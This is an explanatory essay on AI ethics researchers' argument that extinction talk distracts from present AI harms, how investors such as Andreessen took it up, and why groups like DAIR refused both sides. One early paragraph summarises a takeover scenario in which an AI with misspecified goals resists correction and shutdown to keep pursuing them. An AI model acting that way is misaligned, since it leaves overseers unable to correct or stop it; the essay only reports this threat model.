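# How AI ethics researchers responded when industry adopted their argument that existential risk is a distraction

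## The distraction argument and how industry came to repeat it

The distraction argument is the claim that attention to existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) reduces action on the harms that AI already causes. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. From early 2023, as warnings about this risk reached newspapers and parliaments, AI ethics researchers pressed the argument in public and demanded that governments regulate AI companies. Within months, investors and executives who opposed regulation were making much the same point about existential risk, usually without calling for regulation. This is called co-optation, in which the target of a criticism takes over the critic's argument and uses it for an end that the critic rejects. Some of the researchers responded by refusing to side with anyone. Others warned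 that industry was exploiting their scepticism, and ethics groups ended up working on a few laws alongside the safety groups they had criticised.

### Two research communities

AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily M. Bender listed typical examples in their August 2023 *Scientific American* article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. The field's main academic meeting is the Association for Computing Machinery's annual Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). At the 2021 meeting, Bender, the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and the linguist Angelina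 McMillan-Major presented a paper usually called "Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic Parrots" criticised large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for their environmental impact and for the biases they absorb from their training text. Its title likens these models to parrots that string likely words together with no idea of what they mean.

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) later that year, and Hanna became its director of research. The host of Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* introduced DAIR as a "community-rooted" institute meant to counter Big Tech's influence on the research, development and use of AI. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, focuses on the power of the large technology companies. Its staff distrust the industry's vocabulary as well as its products. For example,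 they objected to Stanford University's term "foundation models" because, they argued, it lent scientific authority to these systems and their promoters soon after the Stochastic Parrots paper had set out the systems' harms.

AI safety is research and advocacy on preventing severe accidents, misuse or loss of control, especially with the most capable systems. Not all of it concerns extinction, but AI ethicists object to the extinction scenarios. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to extinction. The first is accident or misuse, such as somebody with bad intentions using AI to design a pathogen deadlier than any in nature. In the second, an AI system pursues goals of its own because its makers failed to specify exactly what they wanted. It resists correction, since a system can reach almost any goal more easily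 if it stays switched on. If it has also become much more intelligent than people, nobody can overrule it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out that reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014), and it reached a mass audience in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, announced that he was leaving Google so that he could criticise the industry freely. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of industry leaders signed it. The signatures made people in AI ethics suspicious, because leaders of the companies whose products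 they had criticised for years were now warning the public about a different danger.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the distraction argument runs as follows.

1. Lawmakers, journalists and the public can attend to only so many problems with AI at a time.
2. Warnings of extinction take up a large share of that attention.
3. Lawmakers therefore neglect the harms that AI is causing now.
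4. AI companies gain, because they escape rules that would constrain their present business.

Swoboda and colleagues collect a range of versions of the argument, which differ in how strongly they assert each step. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch urged policymakers to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy, which commits her to little beyond the third step. Gebru stressed the fourth at the RightsCon digital rights conference in June 2023, calling the extinction story a diversion by the people who were pouring money into AI companies. The editors of *Nature* argued that doomsday talk encourages a race between nations and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that politicians also gain, since they can discuss a distant catastrophe instead of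 explaining what they have failed to do about present problems.

Swoboda and colleagues turn this into a formal argument. Their first premise is that discourse about existential risk raises hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debate while they advocate self-regulation, leads companies to talk about future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Their second premise is that a discourse with these effects distracts from present harms. The argument also needs a premise they don't list, that attention is limited. If a parliament can deal with biased hiring software and engineered pathogens in the same session, more concern about pathogens does not harm the victims of the hiring software.

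The fourth step has a separate weakness. The fact that a company gains from a belief does not show that the belief is false or that the company spread it in order to gain. Gebru's charge is partly about motive, which is hard for outsiders to establish. The first three steps could hold even if every executive who signed the extinction statement was sincere.

### The reply to the pause letter

On 31 March 2023, within days of the pause letter, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published a reply on DAIR's website. They wrote as the listed authors on the Stochastic Parrots paper, which the Future of Life Institute had cited in the letter, and they did not welcome the association. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, and noted that they had proposed similar measures two years earlier. But they complained that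 the letter buried these recommendations under "fearmongering and AI hype", in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

They then named harms that the letter's signatories had left out. They said that companies exploit workers and take data on a huge scale to make products that profit a handful of firms, that synthetic media reproduce oppression and damage the supply of information, and that power is being concentrated in a few hands. They blamed the omission on longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now, and called this view a dangerous ideology that ignores what AI is already doing to people. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", they wrote, in a paragraph that the designer Per Axbom shared in *I also urge you to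 read this just-published message* (2023).

The authors objected to promises of "utopia" as well as predictions of doom, because in their view both exaggerate what the machines can do and lead people to think that the machine is the agent. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they continued. The argument was therefore directed at the companies from the beginning.

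DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* also called for regulation, which its summary said "should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices." Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to be forced to disclose when people are looking at synthetic media, and to document and publish their training data and model designs. They also wanted builders to be accountable for what their products put out. They agreed with the letter's signatories that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, but added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not make them either. They wanted a say for migrants at digitally policed borders, workers traumatised by filtering the output of chatbots, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills.

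Mitchell, who had earlier led ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefit the Future of Life Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", she said. There was some reason to ask about supporters. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor, and Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI before falling out with it. Still, the pause letter is an awkward example for the fourth step of the argument, because a six-month halt to training would have hit the leading AI companies directly, and harder than a duty to publish their data sources. The charge that extinction talk serves the companies fits better with what came next.

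Hanna and Bender made the distraction argument in their Scientific American article that summer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told Congress that generative AI could go "quite wrong". Executives had met President Biden and made voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender called toothless. They accused corporate laboratories of using poor research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and said outsiders could not check that research because the firms withheld their data. In this version of the argument, the companies benefit by making voluntary promises instead of being bound by law.

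Bender made the same case to the US House of Representatives on 18 October 2023. *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023) called talk of malevolent thinking machines "a deflection and a distraction". She considered it a deflection because it locates the danger in the technology rather than in the people who choose how to use it, and a distraction because it draws attention to imaginary scenarios and away from harms that are already occurring. She said an effective law would include disclosure whenever automation is in use, documentation of training data and performance, a clearly accountable person or company for every output, recourse for people harmed by automated systems, and public money for social science and humanities research on the effects of technology. She has kept to this view since. In May 2026 the BBC quoted her on companies that advertise the dangers of their own products,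 and Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) summarised her point as being that this distracts the public from environmental destruction and exploited labour.

Bender's two words, "distraction" and "deflection", help to explain why industry could adopt only part of the argument. Anybody can say that extinction is a distraction, but an investor in AI firms has no use for the charge of deflection because it accuses those firms.

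### Andreessen's version

Meredith Whittaker and Marc Andreessen attacked the idea of existential risk from AI on consecutive days in June 2023. Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI Now Institute, spoke at the re:publica festival in Berlin on 5 June. She described talk of extinction as a way to distract the world from bias, disinformation and surveillance, and the AI boom as a continuation of Big Tech's long assault on people's rights. The next day Andreessen, the billionaire co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published an essay of about 7,000 words, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the firm's website.

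In *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, published on 7 June, the journalist David Meyer (2023) compared Andreessen with Whittaker, whom he had heard in person. He observed that Andreessen was "partially aligned with many Big Tech critics" about the existential-risk camp. Andreessen and Whittaker both called the camp's position unscientific or without evidence, and both tied the new worries about AI to older fights over social media. But Andreessen wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible, while Whittaker would not name a single good use of present AI when Meyer asked, since any such use would require changing the incentives of the companies that build it.

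Andreessen is an accelerationist, someone who wants AI developed at full speed and opposes most regulation of it, and he wrote his essay with lawmakers in mind. In *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, Shin (2023) reports that Andreessen told the Stratechery podcast he had acted because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. He opens the essay by calling the public debate a moral panic, which he says inflates a possibly legitimate worry to "a level of hysteria that ironically makes it harder to confront actually serious concerns". This is the distraction argument, and it rests on the same assumption that attention is scarce. He returns to it near the end, asking what would happen if all the effort now directed at banning AI went into using AI for defence.

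He argues that the extinction scenario makes no testable claim, and asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. He says AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He then questions the motives of those who disagree, using a pattern that economists draw from the prohibition of alcohol in the United States. "Baptists" sincerely want a ban for moral reasons, while "bootleggers" want it because they will profit. He says the bootleggers usually win, and cites as proof the banking reform of 2010, which left the largest banks larger although reformers had wanted to break them up.

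In AI, Andreessen's bootleggers include big companies that would like the government to shield them from competition. In the plan at the end of his essay, quoted in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he argues that large AI companies should be free to build but should not win a government-protected cartel through "incorrect claims of AI risk". Hanna and Bender also thought that the loudest companies were using fear to get the policy they wanted, so their readers might agree with Andreessen up to this point.

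But the two sides expected opposite policies. Hanna and Bender thought that extinction talk would lead to too little regulation, with voluntary pledges and attention to machines that do not exist. Andreessen thought that it would lead to too much, with licences and restrictions that only rich incumbents could afford. One bill could hardly confirm both fears. Both sides said that companies gain from extinction talk, but the AI ethicists meant that companies would escape the law, while Andreessen meant that they would get to write it.

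Marc Andreessen dismisses present harms as well as future ones. He rejects four of five common fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs or cause crippling inequality. He places bias and misinformation under the fear that AI will ruin society, and introduces them with a joke: "If the murder robots don't get us, the hate speech and misinformation will." He treats efforts to limit such output as censorship by a small coastal elite. He calls these concerns "AI alignment", though AI safety researchers use that term for the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. On jobs and inequality, he argues that technology raises productivity and wages, and that sellers want the largest possible market, so the benefits spread.

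He accepts the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but argues that existing criminal law covers it: "We don't even need new laws." He adds the risk that China overtakes the United States, which he considers the greatest of all. In his account, the panic distracts from these two serious concerns, which include none of the harms on the Stochastic Parrots list.

In the same essay, he lists "AI ethicist" with "AI safety expert" and "AI risk researcher" as jobs in which people are "paid to be doomers". That description includes the ethicists who had argued in March that doom was a distraction. He also says openly that his firm is glad to fund as many AI builders as it can, which gives him a financial stake in the outcome at least as large as the salaries he holds against the ethicists.

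The overlap does not prove that Andreessen took the idea from AI ethics. As an investor in AI, he could easily have seen for himself that fear of extinction may be bad for business, and economists have long observed that regulation can protect incumbents. He made the same claim a little over two months after the researchers had, in support of a policy they opposed. If he arrived at it on his own, this fits the definition of co-optation only loosely. The consequence for the researchers was similar either way, since a lawmaker could now hear that extinction was a fantasy from people who wanted strict rules and from people who wanted none.

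Executives made milder versions of the argument, which are weaker cases of co-optation than Andreessen's. Swoboda and colleagues mention Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who said that AI's current problems deserve full attention and doubted the futuristic predictions. They also mention Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, who objected to the emphasis on existential threats around the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and contrasted those threats with immediate and tangible risks. Most people in AI ethics would agree with what Clegg said, and his statement doesn't oppose regulation, but he worked for one of the companies they wanted to regulate. The abstract by Swoboda and colleagues groups Clegg with Gebru and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute as "scholars", a sign of how little the researchers' and industry's versions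 of the argument were being distinguished.

The table sets the researchers' version, as it appears in the March statement and in Bender's testimony, against Andreessen's.

| | AI ethics researchers | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Talk of extinction draws attention away from exploited labour, discrimination and surveillance | Panic about AI makes it harder to deal with criminal misuse and with China |
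| Culprit | AI companies, along with longtermists who spread their hype | Safety campaigners, AI ethicists, and large companies that want a cartel |
| Remedy | Disclosure of training data, accountability for outputs, recourse for people whom automated systems harm | Faster development, enforcement of existing law, AI as a tool of defence |
| View of regulation | Binding rules on companies are the goal | New rules are mostly unnecessary and protect incumbents |

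Andreessen made his view of AI ethics clear in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a 5,200-word piece published on 16 October 2023. It uses the phrase "We believe" 113 times, by Fortune's count (2023), and includes a list of enemies. Andreessen specified that these were bad ideas, not bad people, in a passage that 404 Media quoted along with his view that holding back AI is a form of murder. He wrote that society had suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades under various names. The first he listed was "existential risk", and the others included "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "sustainability", "risk management" and the precautionary principle, as extracted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Axios thought the list was a mistake because the rest of the manifesto made a respectable case that slowing innovation also does harm.

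Two days later, Bender testified to Congress that existential risk was a distraction. She and Andreessen agreed only on that point, and he had just declared both her field and the people she was criticising enemies in the same sentence. Industry used the argument again in 2024, in the fight over California's SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models.

### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

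The researchers and Andreessen share the factual premise that concern about extinction uses up attention that would otherwise go to something more urgent. Swoboda and colleagues checked the researchers' version against the public record. For each of the four effects in their reconstruction, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper comes partly from the side that the distraction argument criticizes. Its reasoning is open enough for readers to judge without trusting the authors.

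They cite the 2024 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They see no evidence that fear of extinction drove this increase. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the fear. That seems right, but dramatic warnings may still have made the products look more powerful and helped to sell them, which is closer to what Gebru and Bender allege.

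They respond to the point about executives' dominance by noting that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Executives in other industries have long had influence with government, and tobacco and energy companies used it to play down risks. It would be new for an industry to exaggerate the danger of its own products. They concede that executives who lobby for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they attribute this to ordinary commercial behaviour.

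Their evidence on corporate messaging is thinner. They observe that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and inaccurate images from Gemini "unacceptable" in February 2024, and that Google took the feature offline. This shows that a company will respond to a present harm that embarrasses it publicly. It is little evidence of how companies treat harms that seldom reach the news, such as data labelers' working conditions, which were near the top of the Stochastic Parrots authors' list.

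The claim about lawmakers matters most because the argument's third step is about them. Swoboda and colleagues offer two American examples. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. They also draw on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, and that ethics organisations had continued to receive funding. Grunewald suggests that alarm about extinction may raise interest in every kind of AI risk. The UK summit concentrated on extreme risks, but Swoboda and colleagues compare it to a climate summit, which nobody faults for leaving out habitat loss.

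On balance they judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported", but they allow for some distraction and give an example in which the two agendas compete. Someone worried about present harms may want developers to focus on removing bias and toxicity from training data, while someone worried about loss of control may think this does nothing for that problem. A developer with one budget, or a regulator with one set of inspectors, would have to choose between the two priorities.

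The case against the distraction argument is stronger than the case for it, but still not strong. Attention to present harms can grow and still be less than it would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. Ruling that out would require a comparison with a legislature that had not heard the warnings, and neither Newsom's signature nor the rise in searches provides one. Search data and opinion surveys also measure the public, and people can hold several worries about AI at once. Crowding-out, if it happens, is more likely in a legislative committee, which has a small staff and a fixed number of hearing days, so a bill that takes up a session may leave no time for another. Researchers could look for it in hearing schedules, staff time and the contents of bills that never reached a vote.

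## Why DAIR and its allies refused both sides, 2023 to 2025

In the autumn of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted a series of AI Insight Forums at which companies, researchers and campaigners told senators what they should regulate. The forum on 6 December was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Janet Haven, the executive director of Data & Society, a nonprofit institute that studies the social effects of AI, argued there that Congress should legislate on other issues instead.

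### Haven and Accountable Tech at the Senate forums

Haven listed harms that researchers had already documented, including racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits and civil rights abuses in policing. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she accepted that lawmakers should take a possible catastrophe into account, but said that such scenarios "should not distract Congress" from controlling the harms Americans were already suffering. She argued that politicians who tried to avert nuclear war knew what nuclear weapons did to people, whereas nobody could prove or disprove a prediction about a superintelligence beyond human control.

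Andreessen had made much the same complaint six months earlier, but he concluded that AI needed no new laws. Haven thought Congress should pass new ones immediately, with mandatory testing and reporting, data protection, and the option to stop using any system that proved unsafe or violated civil rights.

Haven added that these laws would also guard against unforeseen dangers. By testing whether generative AI could help create new poisons, researchers had learned how a model might threaten public safety. A duty to disclose training data would help developers keep instructions for chemical weapons out of that data. For people worried about extinction, she said, the option not to use AI was "an irreplaceable policy lever". She was giving the safety camp a reason to support her laws, and Andreessen's essay contains no similar appeal.

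Her examples weaken her complaint about evidence. If a laboratory can test whether a model helps someone make poison, evidence can be gathered on some extreme risks, and the complaint applies only to the more remote ones. She also treated a machine that attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure as a thought experiment, which is outdated in 2026 because AI systems now find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

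Haven's objection to alignment research holds up better, because it doesn't depend on the odds of extinction. She pointed out that a system could do exactly what its developer intended and still serve a malign government or help a company profit at the public's expense. A complete technical solution to alignment would therefore not settle whether anyone should have built the system. She wanted Congress to make developers consult the communities their products affect, even where this meant putting business interests second.

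Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, had meanwhile criticised Andreessen, who was on the guest list for the second forum, in October. Nicole Gill, the group's co-founder and executive director, warned supporters by email that he would bring his "extreme anti-regulation view" to lawmakers, and asked them to add their names in support of the civil rights advocates who would also attend. She quoted Amba Kak, the executive director of AI Now, who had told a House subcommittee the week before that regulation was essential because companies profit from widening their control over data. Gill's first footnote cites an article in *The Atlantic* called "AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future", a title Andreessen might have endorsed. A footnote is weak evidence of what an organisation believes, and Haven didn't mention Andreessen at all. Still, neither Gill nor Haven treated a shared doubt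 about doomsday as a reason to criticise the industry less.

### A quarrel in somebody else's family

Gebru explicitly rejected both sides on 1 April 2024, when she and Hanna recorded a podcast episode about Andreessen's manifesto. They opened with an April Fool's joke in which Gebru, hardly able to get the words out, announced that they were going all in on AI safety. Hanna added that they had finally seen that AI was all-powerful and threatened humanity's existence.

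She then turned to what she took to be Andreessen's main pretence, that techno-optimism is the opposite of AI safety. She compared his dispute with the safety camp to infighting in a family she didn't want to be close to, whose members would talk it over at a party and shake hands over some millions of dollars. She said he was answering people who wanted to pause AI because it might kill everyone, and did not think people like her were worth addressing. Hanna likewise said that accelerationists and the existential-risk camp argue from within the same view, since both believe that AI is enormously powerful.

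Gebru was wrong that Andreessen had ignored her side. His list of enemies includes "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", as Hanna noted later in the episode. Hanna also distinguished his argument from longtermism. Longtermists worry about people who might exist in the far future, while Andreessen, when he calls slowing AI a form of murder, is talking about people who could die soon without it. Gebru replied that the two arguments were related.

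Gebru's objection is clearer in her aside on universal basic income, which she judged by who would hold the money and power afterwards. She disliked Sam Altman's version because she thought a few men would keep the wealth and pay everybody else just enough to go on buying their products. She liked the version Michael Tubbs had tried as mayor of Stockton, California, although the policy was similar. By this reasoning, she could support a measure that her opponents also supported, but she would look hard at who was proposing it.

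### The TESCREAL theory

The talk of a family came from a theory that Gebru had developed with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who had been a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. They published it that month in the journal *First Monday* as "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Gebru and Torres had previewed the theory at the Truthdig event in 2023, where they said they had started using the acronym TESCREAL for convenience, because whenever they wrote about somebody influential, such as Bostrom, they had to list half a dozen movements he was connected to. Torres went through the seven ideologies as follows.

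| Ideology | What its adherents want, in Torres's account |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | To enhance human beings radically through technology, and in the end to create a superior species |
| Extropianism | The same, as pursued by the first organised transhumanist movement, around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | To reach the point at which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence |
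| Cosmism | To colonise space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | To reason as well as possible, with emotion treated as a source of error |
| Effective altruism | To do the most good possible |
| Longtermism | To act for the sake of the vast number of people who may live in the far future |

Torres traced all this to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and other people to have fewer. Some also imagined moving beyond humanity altogether. Globaia's summary of the paper names the biologist Julian Huxley as the link between eugenics and transhumanism, a word it dates to 1957. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to change individuals directly rather than through generations of selective breeding, and the modern transhumanist movement grew up around that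 prospect in the late 1980s. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its web page about the paper, DAIR says that racist, ableist and sexist attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability".

The theory rules out both camps as allies because it places them in one movement with the same goals. Torres said at the Truthdig event that accelerationists and doomers both look forward to digital minds, immortality and the settlement of space, and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Torres has called their visions of the future "more or less identical". On this view, doomers oppose AGI because they think the risk is too high, and that estimate could change. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, reports Torres's conclusion,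 from a podcast that year, that safety researchers will join the accelerationists in the race to superintelligence once they think they have solved alignment. Torres considers superintelligence a colonial project and opposes building it even if it could be made safe.

DAIR and its allies also distrusted longtermism because of its arithmetic. Torres cited an estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the future, against 1.3 billion now in severe poverty. If a donation lowered the chance of extinction by one part in 10<sup>36</sup>, it would save 10<sup>22</sup> lives on average, far more than everyone alive. Anyone who accepts this calculation will always find something more urgent than the pay of data labellers. Gebru added that longtermism suits billionaires because it lets them set out to save humanity without having to stop exploiting their workers. Torres had left longtermism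 partly because of reading about utopian movements that became violent, in which a perfect future seemed to excuse whatever people did to reach it.

Gebru's best evidence was the history of the AI companies. As she told it, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, who feared AGI or hoped for it, funded DeepMind. When Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others became alarmed and founded OpenAI to make sure that AGI would benefit everyone. Some of OpenAI's staff then decided that it was not careful enough and left to found Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of dollars from donors in the same circles. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023 and launched a new AI company, xAI, the same year. Each time, alarm about somebody else's AGI led to another company trying to build it. *Whose Safety?*, a paper published in November 2026, repeats the point in a critique of anti-Black racism in the field, arguing that the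 threat of apocalypse has not deterred the movement from building AGI but "animates their quest to develop it first".

This history would be just as damaging if nobody involved had ever heard of eugenics. The eugenic ancestry of these ideologies matters less than Gebru and Torres suppose, because people can use an idea without sharing the views of those who first had it. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, founded much of modern statistics, which researchers now use to find racial bias in software. We also can't infer much about any particular person from the theory. According to Globaia's summary, many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and not everyone associated with them holds all the views. For example, someone who fears being killed by AI in the next decade may have no interest in settling other galaxies.

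*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a hostile reply in *Asterisk*, grants that the groups share a philosophical background but notes that Andreessen disagrees about most things with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer. Torres had cited Yudkowsky's question of whether fifty years of torture for one person is worse than an eyelash in the eye of an unimaginable number of people. The article defends the movement's grim thought experiments by saying that academic ethics is full of them. That is true, but Torres would presumably reply that billionaires seldom act on academic ethicists' answers.

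### Boosters and doomers as believers in the same machine

Hanna and Bender refused both sides for a simpler reason, which didn't depend on tracing the origins of either side's ideas. In their *Scientific American* article, they described how promoters of AI and prophets of doom reinforce each other. In their account, corporate labs publish exaggerated research, such as a 155-page Microsoft paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and "AI doomers" then cite it as evidence that all-powerful machines may go rogue. Bender and Hanna generalize this argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. In their view, boosters who expect AI to solve humanity's problems and doomers who expect it to end humanity both assume that immensely powerful AI is on its way, and both are helping to sell it.

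If the belief that boosters and doomers share is false, there is no reason to take sides between them. But Bender and Hanna's case depended on the technology being weak. They wrote in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT could not reason, and that nobody could check OpenAI's claim that its models solved problems absent from their training data. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and no training data contained those solutions. Boosters and doomers were more right about the machines' abilities than Bender and Hanna were.

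Part of the case for refusing both sides still holds as AI systems become more powerful. A powerful system can still discriminate, and its makers can still blame it for what they chose to do with it. Haven's point about alignment becomes stronger, because a more capable system serves a bad purpose more effectively. But the extinction scenario becomes harder to dismiss. Critics who rejected both camps for believing in a fantasy now have to explain why neither is an acceptable partner in restraining a real danger.

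### Whether the good ideas can be separated from the bad

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, think the division between AI ethics and AI safety is largely a stereotype. Because the subject was sensitive, they withheld some of their references to protect individuals. They find real differences between the two groups, especially over how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers also tend to weigh everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, while ethics researchers prioritize the people who bear the heaviest burdens now. But both groups doubt that companies take responsibility seriously, want strong regulation, and fear that design flaws introduced today will be hard to remove later.

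They concede a good deal to Gebru and Bender. Talk of existential risk, they write, helps companies advertise, recruit and attract investors, so well-meaning academics can end up serving corporate interests. They answer the TESCREAL theory by arguing that valuable and objectionable ideas can be "knotted together" in one person or field, and that critics should try to separate them. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and conceptions of it. Nearly everyone shares the concept of justice, but people hold rival conceptions, or detailed accounts, of what justice requires. In the same way, the belief that humanity's destiny lies in AGI belongs to one conception of AI safety, and people who reject that conception can keep the concept and develop a better one.

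Gebru and Torres could reply that they have already done so. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they end their paper by favouring systems built for well-defined tasks over general ones. They want AI to be safe but refuse an alliance, which would mean working with organisations that have their own donors, staff and plans. Bristow and colleagues themselves record the complaint that the safety camp is better organised and better at placing sympathisers in influential jobs. The weaker partner in such an alliance might end up lending its reputation to the other's programme.

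That is a strong reason not to merge the two fields or share an institute or a funder, but a much weaker reason to stay away from a particular bill. Both sides can read a bill before they endorse it, and Haven had already named measures that would serve both.

Häggström, who works mainly on the safety side, wants more than occasional cooperation. He sees ethics and safety researchers as natural allies against accelerationists, who play down every kind of risk. He had expected each camp to be telling the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side and that safety researchers seldom objected to ethicists' work. An ethicist could answer that the side with more money doesn't need to ask for silence. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that she had simply avoided effective altruists until their funding came to dominate her field.

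But this answer holds only if attention to one field takes attention away from the other, and Häggström cites further evidence that it may not. In a 2023 experiment by Friedrich, people who had first encountered AI safety concerns were more supportive of action on AI ethics problems. Like Grunewald's search data, though, the experiment covers the public, not legislators.

Häggström's most serious accusation is that Gebru and Torres maliciously shortened a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had called a takeover by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but had added that these were already occurring and "need to be confronted urgently". According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the addition. In their defence, the missing words don't change Hinton's ranking, which was what offended Gebru. She said in 2023 that he had dismissed her concerns about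 language models as minuscule beside his own. But readers deciding whether to trust Hinton as an ally needed to see the missing words, because they show that he wanted action on bias at once, which is close to the opposite of calling it a distraction.

He also accuses the pair of preferring blame to solutions, and quotes Torres saying that "the hour is late" and that little remained except to name those responsible. This is unfair to Gebru, who had proposed several policies when asked at the Truthdig event. She wanted rules that would make companies prove they were not using stolen data, let them take people's data only if those people opted in, and make it harder for them to exploit labour. She thought existing agencies could enforce much of this, because AI companies do ordinary things that regulators already oversee.

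Häggström's explanation of why ethicists dismiss existential risk is also weak. He suggests that many lean towards identity politics and struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill the privileged along with everyone else. He labels this as speculation, but he is still explaining his opponents' view by their background instead of answering it, which is what he condemns Gebru and Torres for doing. His advice to his own side is more useful. He thinks safety researchers should stop appealing to the interests of people thousands or millions of years in the future and talk about the danger to people alive now. Most of the objections to longtermism would not apply to a safety campaigner who did that.

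He gives Torres some credit on the sociology. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement and kept racing, and talk of slowing AI down was nearly taboo among safety researchers for years, until around 2022. Safety researchers who now call for a slowdown look like evidence against the TESCREAL theory, but Torres can say that they will change their minds when they believe alignment is solved. Nobody can check that prediction until it happens. Haven had the same complaint about the extinction scenario.

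Gebru and Hanna had decided not to associate with accelerationists, but not everyone on the ethics side kept the same distance. In June 2023 Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on the same side of a public debate against the claim that AI poses an existential risk. Häggström, who counts LeCun among the accelerationists, calls the pairing somewhat awkward.

### How far apart the researchers work

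If the refusal reflected a wider separation between safety and ethics research, researchers in the two fields should tend not to work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for this pattern in 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences, including FAccT, held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics, then had a language model discard papers that matched by accident. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, written by 20,690 authors, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They classified the authors in the same way, using the keywords in all of each author's papers.

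They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, with a tie between any two who had co-written a paper. By their measure, 83.1% of the ties joined people from the same camp. The figure would be about 50% if the two camps were of similar size and their members chose co-authors at random. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their ties within their own camp, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than either because a tie between the camps lowers both camps' percentages but counts only once in the total.

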